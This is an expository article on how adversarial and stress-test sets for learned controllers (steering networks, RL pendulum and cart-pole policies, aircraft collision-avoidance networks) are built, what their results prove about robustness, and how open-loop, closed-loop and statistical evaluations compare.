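# Adversarial test sets for learned controllers: how they are built and what they prove about robustness

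## Learned controllers and the test sets used on them

A learned controller is a trained model whose output determines what a machine does next, either directly or through a simple control law. The machine may be a car, an aircraft, a robot arm or, in much research, a simulated pendulum. At each step the controller receives an observation, such as a camera image or a list of speeds and angles, and returns an action, such as a steering angle or a motor torque. Researchers call the mapping from observations to actions a policy and write it a = π(s), where s is the observation and a is the action. When the sensors report everything that matters about the machine, s is its full state. An engineer writes the mapping for a conventional controller as an equation, but a learned controller's mapping is stored in a model's parameters, often hundreds of thousands of them, and nobody can tell from reading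 them what the machine will do in an untried situation.

Developers mostly train such policies in one of two ways, both of which improve an average measure of performance. The simpler is behaviour cloning, which Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) describe in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*. Developers collect pairs of situations and actions from an expert driver, then adjust the policy's parameters to minimise the average difference between its actions and the expert's. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts by trial and error, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward at each step. Training raises the expected total reward, or expected return.

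A controller is robust to the extent that it still behaves acceptably when its inputs, its surroundings or the machine it controls differ from those in training. Testers draw the cases in a nominal test set from the training conditions without looking for hard ones, so the set gives little information about robustness. An adversarial test set consists of cases that testers chose or searched for because those cases are likely to make the controller fail. Engineers often call it a stress-test set when they don't assume an attacker.

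### Small errors in a closed loop

A lane-keeping network might receive a camera image and steer the car ten times a second. Suppose correct steering would remove a fifth of the car's offset from the lane centre at each step, but the network steers slightly wrong and its error pushes the car 2 cm to the right each time. If the car is e centimetres right of centre, its next offset is 0.8e + 2. Starting from the centre, the car drifts out to 10 cm, where the correction and the error cancel, and stays at that offset, which is too small for a passenger to notice.

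The error of a cloned policy may plausibly grow with the offset, because the human drivers it copied seldom strayed from the centre and the network has had little training on views of the road from anywhere else. Each wrong action then leads to an input on which the network does worse. If the error is 2 + 0.3e, the next offset becomes 1.1e + 2, and after ten steps the car is 32 cm out. In a lane 3.5 m wide, a car 1.8 m wide has 85 cm to spare on each side, so it crosses the line at the eighteenth step, less than two seconds after starting from the centre.

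A test of both networks on images recorded by a careful human driver would show no difference between them, because e is zero in every image and both are wrong by 2 cm. This is an open-loop test, in which the model's output has no effect on its next input. In a closed-loop test, the output changes the situation and therefore the next input, and the difference between the factors 0.8 and 1.1 shows up only there. Open-loop tests remain popular because they are cheap; they need recordings but no simulator or test track.

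Closed-loop tests can also omit other vehicles' reactions to the car under test. Rahmani and colleagues point out that popular traffic simulators typically move the surrounding vehicles by simple rules or replay recorded trajectories. A replayed car does not brake when the tested car cuts in front of it, so the controller's actions affect the tested car's motion but not the replayed car's.

Tests also differ in how much of the machine they cover. Unit evaluation tests the trained model on its own, while system testing covers the whole machine, including sensors, model, brakes and any independent safety monitor. Car makers have long done both. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, gives the example of curtain air bags. Engineers measure how fast the bag inflates and how much it holds, over a range of temperatures and impacts, and they also crash whole cars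 in a laboratory. This works because they can define and recreate an air bag's operating conditions, but a driving policy operates on public roads, where conditions are too varied for anyone to list.

Unit evaluation can underestimate or overestimate how safe the whole car is. A network that misreads one image in a thousand may do no harm if a radar-triggered brake compensates for the mistake, while a network with a perfect score may fail in the car because its images arrive a fifth of a second late.

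### The five choices behind an adversarial test set

Anyone who builds an adversarial test set has to make five choices, and a score on it is hard to interpret without knowing what they were.

The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the makers intend the system to work (safety standards call it the "operational design domain"). If a lane-keeper is meant for motorways by day, a buyer learns nothing new from its failure on a snowy farm track at night. Makers may be tempted to redefine the domain to exclude an awkward failure.

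Testers must also decide what they may vary. Small input changes, such as a few grey levels added to some pixels or a little noise on a speed reading, alter the numbers that reach the model while the scene looks the same to a person. Meaningful changes of scene alter the world in front of the sensor, as when the sun drops low, a strip of fresh tar runs across the lane at an angle, or a lorry stops on the hard shoulder. Unlike a few added grey levels, these may change the correct action. Sequences of disturbances spread the difficulty over time, as with a run of gusts or a string of moves by another driver, none of which would do harm alone. With five possible gust strengths at each of twenty moments, there are 5²⁰ possible sequences, or about 95 trillion.

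The perturbation budget limits how far a test may alter an input or disturb the machine. For images, researchers often cap the change to each pixel: |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, where δᵢ is the change and ε might be 4 levels out of 255. For gusts, they might cap the peak force or the total push over a minute. A test needs some budget because every controller fails if the image is black or the wind is strong enough. But passing is evidence of robustness only to changes within that budget. A network that withstands every change of up to 4 grey levels may fail at 5, and ordinary fog changes nearly every pixel by far more than that.

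Engineers can write test cases by hand, from accident reports and experience. These cases are easy to defend as realistic, but they are limited to what somebody thought of. Testers can instead sample cases at random, which gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate if the samples follow the conditions of real use, but seldom finds rare failures. Search finds them more often by using an optimiser, which runs a case, measures how close the machine came to failing, and uses the result to pick the next case. Engineers call this falsification when the search looks for a violation of a written requirement. Testers can also train an opponent, another policy rewarded for making the tested one fail. An opponent or attack built or retrained against the model under test is an adaptive adversary, and it is generally a harder test than attacks collected on other models.

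The last choice is the oracle, the rule for deciding whether the behaviour in a test case counts as a failure. A rule such as "the wheel crossed the line" is easy to check. In an open-loop test, the usual oracle is distance from what a human driver did, which is less reliable because two different steering angles may both be safe. An oracle can also miss a whole class of failures, as in the study described next.

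### Good averages and persistent failures

In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) looked for bad behaviour in controllers with good mean returns on two of the easiest standard problems in reinforcement learning. In the pendulum task, a weak motor must swing a hanging rod upright and hold it there. The reward at each step is −θ² − 0.1ω² − 0.001a², where θ is the angle from upright, ω the angular velocity and a the torque, so a perfect score is zero. An episode lasts 200 steps of 0.05 seconds. In the cart-pole swing-up, a cart on a rail must swing up a pole hinged to it and keep it balanced without running off the end of the rail.

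For each task they trained a deep network and then derived simpler controllers from it: a small network with a single layer of 10 or 25 neurons, and short algebraic formulas that an evolutionary program fitted to the deep network's behaviour, with a further round of tuning. They also tested a pendulum formula that Mikel Landajuela and colleagues had published in 2021:

a = −7.08 sin θ − (13.39 sin θ + 3.12ω) / cos θ + 0.27

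Engineers like such a controller because it fits on one line and a person can inspect it. It also scores about as well as the deep network, with a mean return of −150 over 100 episodes, compared with −149 for the network.

Cyranka and colleagues tested the pendulum controllers by changing the numerical method that the simulator uses to advance time in small steps. The controllers had trained under semi-implicit Euler, which updates the velocity first and uses the new value to compute the position. The test switched to explicit Euler, which computes the new position from the old velocity. Both methods approximate the same physical pendulum, so a controller fit for a real one should not depend on which method the simulator uses.

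They searched for bad runs with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws a batch of starting states, runs an episode from each, and shifts the next batch towards the states that led to the largest accumulated penalty. They wanted to find what they call persistent solutions, runs that never come within a set distance ε of the desired resting state. For the pendulum, the penalty was the reward with its sign reversed. The cart-pole's native reward, cos θ, depends only on the pole, so a controller could hold the pole upright while the cart kept accelerating and still collect nearly the full reward until the episode stopped. To catch this, they added the squared velocities of cart and pole to the penalty and switched off the rule that ends an episode when the cart leaves its track. The search then found exactly this behaviour in one of the formulas.

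| Pendulum controller | Mean return, training simulator | Mean return, explicit Euler | Worst 1,000-step run found, training simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published formula | −150 | −703 | −874 |
| New formulas (two tunings) | −207 and −165 | −604 and −659 | −9,870 |
| Small network, 10 neurons | −157 | −304 | −927 |
| Deep network | −149 | −138 | −426 |

The figure of −9,870 did not require a change of simulator. It equals −π² per step, the reward for a pendulum that hangs straight down, motionless, for the entire run.

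Several of the pendulum failures never end. Under explicit Euler at the usual step size, the published formula can keep the rod spinning through a full turn every 28 steps (1.4 seconds). In the training simulator, the same formula brought the rod to rest upright from all 100 starts.

A simulated orbit might be an artefact of rounding, so Cyranka and colleagues proved that their orbits exist. They wrote each orbit as a solution of G(x) = 0, where x lists all the states in the cycle and G measures the difference between each state and the one the simulator produces from the state before it. The first state is compared with the one produced from the last. The search supplies an approximate solution x̄. A program then bounds three quantities: Y, the size of the step by which one Newton-style correction would move x̄; Z₀, the inaccuracy of the matrix used for that correction; and Z₂, how much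 the derivative of G can change within a distance r* of x̄. If Z₀ + Z₂ < 1 and Y/(1 − Z₀ − Z₂) ≤ r*, the correction brings points in this region closer together, and exactly one true orbit lies within r* of the approximate one. The program does these calculations in interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, so rounding errors cannot invalidate the proof.

I think the cart-pole results are more uncomfortable for anyone who trusts a mean. With the semi-implicit recipe and a halved time step, the deep network averaged 761 over 100 episodes with a standard deviation of 18, far better and steadier than the formula's 475 ± 194. But the search found a run in which the deep network scored about −396,000 on the stricter measure that counts velocities. The formula's worst run under the same conditions scored about −11,000.

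That comparison also counts against the conjecture by Cyranka and colleagues that robustness rises with the number of parameters. When the simulator changes, mean returns do rise with the number of parameters on both tasks, but the worst cases do not always follow that order. Two toy problems with a handful of controllers are also weak evidence for a general rule. The experiments give solid evidence for a narrower claim, that a controller can have a high mean return with a small spread and still sometimes behave about as badly as the task allows.

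They do not show how often such behaviour would occur, because the search was free to pick its starting states and did not measure how likely those states are in use. The orbits are stable, so a pendulum that starts near one falls into it, and failure does not require hitting an exact starting state. But a stable orbit may still attract only a small fraction of the possible starts. If one start in a thousand led to failure, a test of 100 random episodes would find no failures about nine times in ten, since 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905.

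### What a run without failures proves

That last calculation, turned round, gives the rule of three. Suppose a controller fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, one asks how large p could be before the clean run becomes implausible, and the usual threshold for that is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

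For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If a controller completes 100 episodes without failure, its failure rate is at most about 3%, with 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were above 3/n, n episodes without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time.

The derivation requires trials that are independent, share the same p, and come from the conditions in which the controller will work. Testers deliberately violate the third requirement when they build an adversarial test set. The failure rate on such a set therefore doesn't estimate the failure rate on the road, and passing 1,000 cases chosen for their difficulty doesn't show that the road rate is below 0.3%. To estimate the road rate from these tests, testers must know how much more likely they made each dangerous event and reweight the results accordingly.

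Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They treated each mile as a trial and calculated how many miles a fleet must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. Their formula is n = ln(1 − C)/ln R, where C is the confidence and R is the probability of driving a mile without a fatality. It gives 275 million miles, as does the shortcut of dividing 3 by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

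That is the best case, in which nobody is killed. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock estimate that showing the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, would take 11 billion miles. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion. Bounding the rates of more common events takes far fewer miles, 3.9 million without an injury or 1.6 million without a reported crash. The required distance grows as the failure rate falls, so a safer controller takes longer to verify. As a result, according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), it may be impossible to gauge the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them are already on the road.

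### Adversarial tests and their rivals

These difficulties are the main argument that adversarial tests must come before any judgement of robustness. Averages hide rare failures, and random testing needs an impractical number of trials to reveal them. An adversarial search can find one in an afternoon, and a single confirmed failure inside the operating domain refutes the claim that there are none. A pass is much harder to interpret because it may reflect a sound controller, a weak search or too small a search budget, and we cannot distinguish these cases from the score alone.

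Statistics from ordinary operation are one rival to the claim, and they have become a stronger one since 2016. Waymo, the American driverless taxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same cities, which is roughly three crashes instead of about 58. An independent analysis, reported in the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, supports the general picture with less data. Over about 50 million driverless miles, the company's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. Their overall crash rate was 68% lower, though it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

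Waymo's driving record contains real cases in their real proportions, which no adversarial test set can offer. The distance driven is also close to 275 million miles, but the conclusion about deaths doesn't follow, because that bound requires a run without fatalities and Waymo's tables count deaths only together with serious injuries. The evidence also arrives after the cars are in service. Waymo treats it as retrospective and relies on a separate safety case to decide when its system is ready. The evidence applies only to the streets and weather the cars have driven in, and after each major software change it is unclear how many of the old miles still count.

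The other alternative to adversarial testing is mathematical proof. A proof can cover every state in a defined set, including those that no tester would think of, and researchers have completed such proofs for networks designed for aircraft collision avoidance. Where a proof exists, searching the same set for failures is redundant. One obstacle to proof is the size of the network. When Cyranka and colleagues tried to bound the penalties of their deep cart-pole network over a long episode, the intervals widened at each step until they were useless, even though the network had only two layers, of 400 and 300 units, and the problem was a toy one. The other obstacle is that a proof applies to a model of the machine. A proof that a pendulum controller always succeeds in a simulation using semi-implicit Euler would not guarantee success under explicit Euler, let alone on a physical pendulum with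 a worn bearing.

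## Steering networks tested on altered road images

The simplest way to test a driving network in isolation is to alter recorded road images, feed them to the network and check the steering angles it outputs. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) automated this procedure in *DeepTest*, including the difficult step of deciding which angles are wrong.

### How DeepTest makes and judges its images

The networks came from a contest in which Udacity, an online school, asked entrants to predict a driver's steering angle from dashboard video. Tian and colleagues tested Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had finished second, third and sixth. Each network returns a number between −1 (25° to the left) and 1 (25° to the right), and none controls braking or acceleration. Epoch uses one image at a time, Rambo uses the differences between three consecutive images, and Chauffeur uses features from the last hundred.

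DeepTest alters images in nine ways. Adding a constant to every pixel brightens the image, and multiplying every pixel by a constant raises the contrast. Shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating imitate a camera that has moved. Blurring filters average each pixel with its neighbours, and Photoshop filters add rain and fog. The perturbation budget is a table of strengths, such as brightening by 10 to 100 levels or rotating by 3° to 30°.

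There are too many combinations of these alterations to try them all, so Tian and colleagues used neuron coverage to choose among them. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test image has activated. A neuron counts as activated if its output, scaled against the rest of its layer, exceeds 0.2. The search takes a recorded image, applies two alterations at random strengths, and checks whether the result activates any new neurons. If so, it keeps the new image for further altering and gives those two alterations priority. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it moves on. Starting from 100 recorded images, the search raised coverage of Chauffeur's image-processing part from 46% to 88%.

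The altered images have no correct answers of their own, because nobody ever drove through the painted fog. Tian and colleagues filled the gap with a metamorphic rule, which is a statement about how a program's outputs on related inputs should relate to one another. A tester who doesn't know what an addition program should return for two large numbers can still check that swapping them makes no difference. For steering, the rule is that the angle should barely change when only the weather does. Demanding identical angles would flag harmless wobbles, so the rule allows some slack:

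(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ · MSE

Here θ̂ is the human driver's angle for the recorded image, θₜ is the network's angle for the altered one, MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered images, and λ sets the tolerance.

Suppose the driver steered 5° right in an image (θ̂ = 0.20) and Chauffeur outputs 0.24 (6° right) for the clear version. Tian and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.06 for Chauffeur, so with λ = 5 the rule allows a squared error of 0.30, which is an error of up to 0.55, or 13.7°. If fog changes the output to −0.40 (10° left), the squared error is 0.60² = 0.36 and the image counts as a failure. If rain changes the output to −0.20 (5° left), the squared error is 0.40² = 0.16 and the image passes, although the network is steering the wrong way.

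The tolerance may have been much stricter than that. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) lists Chauffeur's contest score of 0.058 as a root-mean-square error. The mean squared error would then be about 0.0034 and the tolerance at λ = 5 would be 3.2°, so the rainy image would fail too. It is unclear which tolerance was used for the published counts.

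| Alteration | Failures, λ = 1 | Failures, λ = 5 | Failures, λ = 10 | False alarms, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single simple alteration | 23,391 | 330 | 3 | 27 |
| Rain | 6,133 | 741 | 63 | 23 |
| Fog | 9,018 | 4,448 | 2,801 | 34 |
| Coverage-guided combinations | 1,148 | 820 | 597 | 46 |
| Total | 39,690 | 6,339 | 3,464 | 130 |

Tian and colleagues give the 6,339 failures found at the middle setting as their main result. They reviewed these failures and agreed that 130, about 2%, were false alarms in which the network's steering angle was safe. They call this check subjective, and it had no outside raters. The Rambo network produced 4,112 of the failures on images with fog added in Photoshop, so the total mostly reflects one network's errors under one filter.

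The first row also depends on a second threshold. A large rotation may change the correct steering angle, so for simple alterations Tian and colleagues counted only settings where the average squared error stayed within 0.03 of its value on unaltered images. This filter removes false alarms, but it can also remove the worst weaknesses. If a network did badly on nearly every image at one brightness setting, its average error would rise and the filter would drop that setting. They did not apply the filter to rain or fog. Epoch's error was 0.10 on clear images and 0.18 in fog, so the filter would have excluded its fog failures.

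Tian and colleagues also used the altered images to improve Epoch. After they retrained it on a mixture of original, rainy and foggy images, its error on other foggy images fell from 0.18 to 0.10, and on rainy ones from 0.13 to 0.07. But the same filters produced the training and test images, so the improvement may not carry over to real fog.

### Whether neuron coverage measures anything useful

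Neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a test set activates, is appealing by analogy with ordinary software testing, where a line of code that no test has run may hide a bug. *DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017) introduced the measure and argued that counting lines is of little use for testing a network, since every image passes through much the same code. Counting activated neurons distinguishes better between tests. A standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits activated only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three digit-reading networks.

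A test set with higher coverage is not necessarily a better one. A neuron that has exceeded 0.2 once may still contribute to a mistake in a different combination with its neighbours. In DeepTest, the rank correlation between coverage and steering angle was 0.78 for Epoch but −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo. Tian and colleagues took all three as support because they were statistically significant, but with thousands of images even a negligible correlation can be significant. In the largest of Rambo's three sub-networks, 100 unaltered images had already activated 97% of the neurons, so the search had few neurons left to cover, yet Rambo was the network that failed thousands of times in fog.

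Larger studies of image classifiers have produced less favourable results for coverage measures. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong and colleagues, 2019) compared several of these measures with robustness. According to *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022), high coverage didn't imply robustness in the 100 networks Dong and colleagues studied, and retraining that raised coverage didn't reliably make a network more robust. The 2022 article also reports that Harel-Canada and colleagues found fewer test inputs when they took coverage into account.

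*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) offers a partial defence of coverage. Coverage-driven tests uncovered fewer defects than gradient-based tests, but some of those defects remained after the network was retrained on the gradient-based tests, so the two methods were finding different defects. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, still offer a tool that uses coverage to assess whether testing has been adequate, and tried it on a network that steers an aircraft by camera. DeepTest's coverage-guided search also found many failures, 820 from 1,339 generated images. But Tian and colleagues give no count for randomly stacked alterations, so the stacking may explain the failures better than the guidance does. Coverage seems defensible as a way to add variety to a search, but there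 is little evidence for using it to decide when to stop testing.

### Whether errors on recorded images predict bad driving

All of this assumes that a network with larger errors on recorded images drives worse. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, tested that assumption by training 45 steering networks and letting them drive in CARLA, an urban driving simulator. The networks differed in depth, training method and amount of training data, which ranged from 12 minutes to 80 hours of driving. Each evaluation consisted of 25 trips with other traffic, in a town and weather absent from the training data. An expert program handled the throttle and brake.

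For the usual set-up, a single forward camera on a car that an expert drives well, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of completed trips had a magnitude of only 0.39, so the error accounted for about 15% of the variation in success. Two networks had the same squared error in the new town, 0.0066, but one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%.

Better test images raised the correlation considerably. It rose to 0.54 when Codevilla and colleagues added recordings in which the expert had to recover from random pushes on the steering, and to 0.77 with two more cameras facing 30° to either side. These images resemble what a car sees after it has started to go off course. Changing the error measure also helped. Absolute error gave 0.61 on the basic images, and scoring only whether the network chose left, right or straight gave 0.65. Adding up the errors over successive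 moments, which should catch a steady pull to one side, did not help.

Codevilla and colleagues calculated these figures after dropping the worse half of the networks, as ranked by the offline measure. Narrowing the range this way usually lowers a correlation. Still, developers mostly have to choose among networks that all look good. In six of twelve such choices, the network with the lowest squared error drove best.

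A correlation across networks doesn't show whether an open-loop test gives the right result for a particular situation, which matters more for an adversarial test set. Ul Haq and colleagues examined this with Chauffeur and a fourth contest entry, Autumn. They generated 50 random scenarios in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator, and ran each in both modes. A network passed in open loop if its average error was below 2.5°, and in closed loop if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre.

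Each network passed 26 of the 50 scenarios in open loop. Autumn then failed 22 of those 26 in closed loop, and Chauffeur failed 17. In one scenario the error on every image was below 1°, but the car still ended up more than 1.5 m from the lane centre. Neither network failed a scenario in open loop and passed it in closed loop.

Ul Haq and colleagues conclude that open-loop testing is more optimistic than closed-loop testing, which is clearly right for these networks. The networks never passed a scenario in closed loop that they had failed in open loop, but they drove so poorly in the simulator that this is weaker evidence than it looks. Autumn passed only four scenarios in closed loop. If the two results were independent, all four would still be among its 26 open-loop passes about 6% of the time. For Chauffeur, which passed nine scenarios in closed loop, the probability is about 0.1%, which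 is much better evidence that large errors on images lead to bad driving.

Testers could run fewer simulations if they knew in which kinds of scenario open-loop results can be trusted. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) looked for such scenarios using a third network and more than 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours to simulate. None of the road, weather or traffic conditions they found predicted agreement between open-loop and simulator results with a probability above 71%.

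### One bad frame and a run of them

Errors on single images can also overstate the danger, because the steering can turn only so far before the next image arrives, and the commands from later images soon replace the mistaken one (von Stein, Shriver and Elbaum, 2023, *DeepManeuver*).

At 40 km/h with the wheel turned fully to one side, their simulated car turns by about 30° a second, and its camera takes 15 images a second. Even if one altered image made the wheel turn fully in an instant, the car would turn by only 2° and move about a centimetre sideways before the next image arrived. A network that otherwise steers well would then steer back. If every image for a second had the same effect, the car would end up pointing 30° off course and nearly 3 m to the side.

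An attacker therefore needs an alteration that keeps working as the car moves. Von Stein and colleagues used a roadside billboard, which took up about 1% of the image at a distance of 28 m. An earlier method, DeepBillboard, records images from a normal drive past the board and computes one pattern that pushes the steering the desired way in all of them. Once the pattern makes the car swerve, however, its camera captures the board from positions that were not in the recording, and the pattern becomes less effective.

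DeepManeuver computes the pattern while the simulated car is moving. At each step it takes the newest image and adjusts the pattern η to minimise

L₁(N(imgₙ + η), targetₙ) + Σₜ₌₀ⁿ⁻¹ L₂(N(imgₜ + η), ψₜ)

where N is the network. The first term is the gap between the network's output for the newest image and the steering that the attacker wants next. The sum covers all earlier images and penalises any change from ψₜ, the steering that the car actually carried out at step t. Without it, a pattern that worked well now might no longer have brought the car to its present position. The simulator then advances one step with the new pattern on the board, and the calculation repeats. The result is a single fixed picture, which von Stein and colleagues tested in fresh runs.

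Von Stein and colleagues attacked a copy of a well-known Nvidia steering network on a straight road and two curves, trying to force the car off each side. With a board of 10 × 10 coloured squares on the straight road, DeepBillboard never forced the car off to the left in 500 runs, while DeepManeuver did so in 30.4%. Across all the combinations, DeepManeuver's success rate was 20.7 percentage points higher. They also gave DeepBillboard two of DeepManeuver's other refinements, random noise on the images and a second normal drive. Averaged over their table, this improved version trailed DeepManeuver by 8.6 points, so adapting to the car's movement accounts for less than half of the gain.

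The direction of the push affected the results more than the choice of method. On the same straight road, with the same board, both methods forced the car off to the right in over 99% of runs. Von Stein and colleagues attribute this to a training set with more right turns than left. A tester who had tried only leftward pushes with the older method would have concluded that the network was robust.

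### Benchmarks between open and closed loop

Newer driving networks usually output a path for the next few seconds, which a simple control law follows, and researchers call them planners. The traditional open-loop score for a planner is the average distance between its path and the human driver's. In *NAVSIM* (2024), Dauner and colleagues replaced that distance with a check on where the path leads. The planner sees recorded camera images once and commits itself to four seconds of driving. A simplified simulation then moves the car along the path while the other traffic replays its recorded motion. The score is

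NC · DAC · (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC falls to a half or zero if the car causes a collision, and DAC falls to zero if the car leaves the drivable area, so either can reduce the overall score to zero. TTC measures whether the car avoids coming within moments of a collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route. A safe, comfortable plan that makes only 60% of the possible progress still scores 0.83.

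*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published NAVSIM scores with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in CARLA. The rank correlation was 0.90. Plain distance from the human path had no significant correlation with the Bench2Drive results. The NAVSIM score is a large advance on the squared steering error of 2018, but the 0.90 correlation comes from only eight planners, and a standard approximation puts its 95% confidence interval at roughly 0.5 to 0.98.

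The main exception is SafeDrive, a planner that scored best of the eight on recorded images for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping its distance, but came fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues blame over-cautious driving, which Bench2Drive penalises. Their own data cast doubt on this, because two of the planners that overtook SafeDrive had made less progress than it did in NAVSIM, and the version of the scoring behind these figures reports slow driving separately. SafeDrive's drop in rank has yet to be explained.

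In NAVSIM, a planner still never has to respond to the results of its own mistakes. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) partly addressed this in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* by adding a second stage, now known as NAVSIM v2. Before testing, they reconstruct each scene in three dimensions and render camera views from about a dozen other positions, up to 2 m to either side of where the human driver was four seconds later. The planner first drives from the real images, then plans again from every rendered position. The positions nearest the end of its first path count most. The final score is the product of the scores from the two stages. This takes 13 runs of the planner per scene, compared with 80 for eight seconds of full simulation.

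Cao and colleagues compared the method's scores for 83 planners with closed-loop scores from the nuPlan simulator. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. The planners received exact positions of the road and traffic rather than camera images, so the result doesn't cover vision errors.

A separate experiment with a camera-based planner partly fills that gap. The planner scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on rendered images from the same positions, so the rendering itself had little effect. From the displaced positions it scored 44.2. DrivoR, the best camera-based planner on the public leaderboard in March 2026, had a lane-keeping score of 94.8 on the recorded images and 56.0 on the displaced ones. Part of that drop may reflect starting off-centre, but it fits what Codevilla and colleagues saw with their side-facing cameras, which was that the informative images are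 those from places where a good driver would not have been.

Full closed-loop testing is also becoming more realistic. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the AlpaSim simulator now renders photorealistic camera images as the car moves, so testers no longer have to choose between realistic images and a closed loop. However, the correlations with NAVSIM scores all compare one simulation with another, and Cao and colleagues expressly do not claim a correlation with the performance of real vehicles. The correlations are also between averages, so they help a developer choose the better of two planners, but a planner near the top of both rankings can still pass a particular scene in open loop and crash in the same scene in closed loop.

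## Aircraft collision avoidance

Aircraft collision avoidance systems use a few numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, rather than camera images, and their failures are easy to define. Researchers have therefore been able to search whole simulated encounters for the most likely failures, and to prove properties of neural networks that could do the same job.

### A table and the networks that imitate it

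Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It projects the paths of both aircraft forward in straight lines and, if the aircraft would pass too close, instructs the pilot to climb, descend or level off. Its designers wrote the logic as a long list of rules. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025), these rules produce many unnecessary alerts in dense traffic, and the effects of small changes to them are hard to predict.

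The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore backed a successor, ACAS X, whose logic is an optimised table of numbers. Engineers divide the possible encounters into a grid of states. In ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, a state combines the height difference, both vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time left before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The engineers attach a large penalty to a collision and small ones to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. A program then works backwards from the moment of collision. For each state and each advisory, it averages the values of the states that might follow, weighted by their probabilities, and stores the result. In flight, the system looks up the current state and issues the advisory with the best value. Because engineers didn't specify by hand what the system should do in each state, it poses much the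 same testing problem as a learned controller.

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns. Its table for turn advisories has seven variables: the distance to the intruder (the other aircraft), its direction, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until vertical separation is lost, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak turn of 1.5° a second to the left or right, and a strong turn of 3° a second to the left or right. With 120 million grid points, the table holds 600 million numbers and needs more than 2 GB, too much for existing certified aircraft computers.

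Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a neural network to reproduce the table in 2.4 MB. Ordinary squared error worked poorly as a training loss because the two best advisories often have nearly equal values, so a small numerical error can swap them. Julian and colleagues therefore penalised errors more heavily when the network undervalued the best advisory or overvalued the others. This raised the share of turn advisories that the network reproduced from 72–74% to 90–94%. A disagreement with the table is not necessarily a failure, since the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency over millions of simulated encounters. They attribute this to the network smoothing out the gaps between grid points.

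The developers later sped up the calculation by splitting it among 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network takes the other five variables as input and returns a score for each of the five advisories, with the lowest score marking the best one. Each has six hidden layers with 300 neurons in total, and all 45 networks together take up less than 3 MB.

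### A search for the most likely failure

Airline jets now collide in mid-air about once every 650 million flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a new system is no worse would take nearly 2 billion flight hours without a collision, or 26 years of the world's jet traffic. Simulation is faster, but random simulation rarely produces a failure. Searching for any failure at all is too easy, because a pilot who dives at the last moment can defeat any avoidance system, so developers need to know which failures are most likely.

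Adaptive stress testing is a method for finding them. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the simulator as a black box that contains the system under test and everything around it. At each step, the search chooses a disturbance x, which can be anything with a known probability, such as a gust, a sensor error or another pilot's manoeuvre. The simulator moves on one step and returns the probability of that disturbance in the current state, p(x | s). It also reports whether a failure has occurred and, at the end of the run, by what distance d the run missed one. The search needs no access to the code of the system under test. Its goal is to maximise

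p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … · p(xₙ | sₙ)

over all runs that end in failure. Reinforcement learning maximises a sum rather than a product, so Lee and colleagues use logarithms. The reward is

- log p(x | s) at each step before the end,
- a constant R, zero or positive, if the run ends in failure,
- −d if the run ends without one.

The step rewards are log probabilities, so they add up to the log probability of the whole run. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) assigns zero for a failure and a large fixed penalty for a run without one, with the miss distance as an optional addition.

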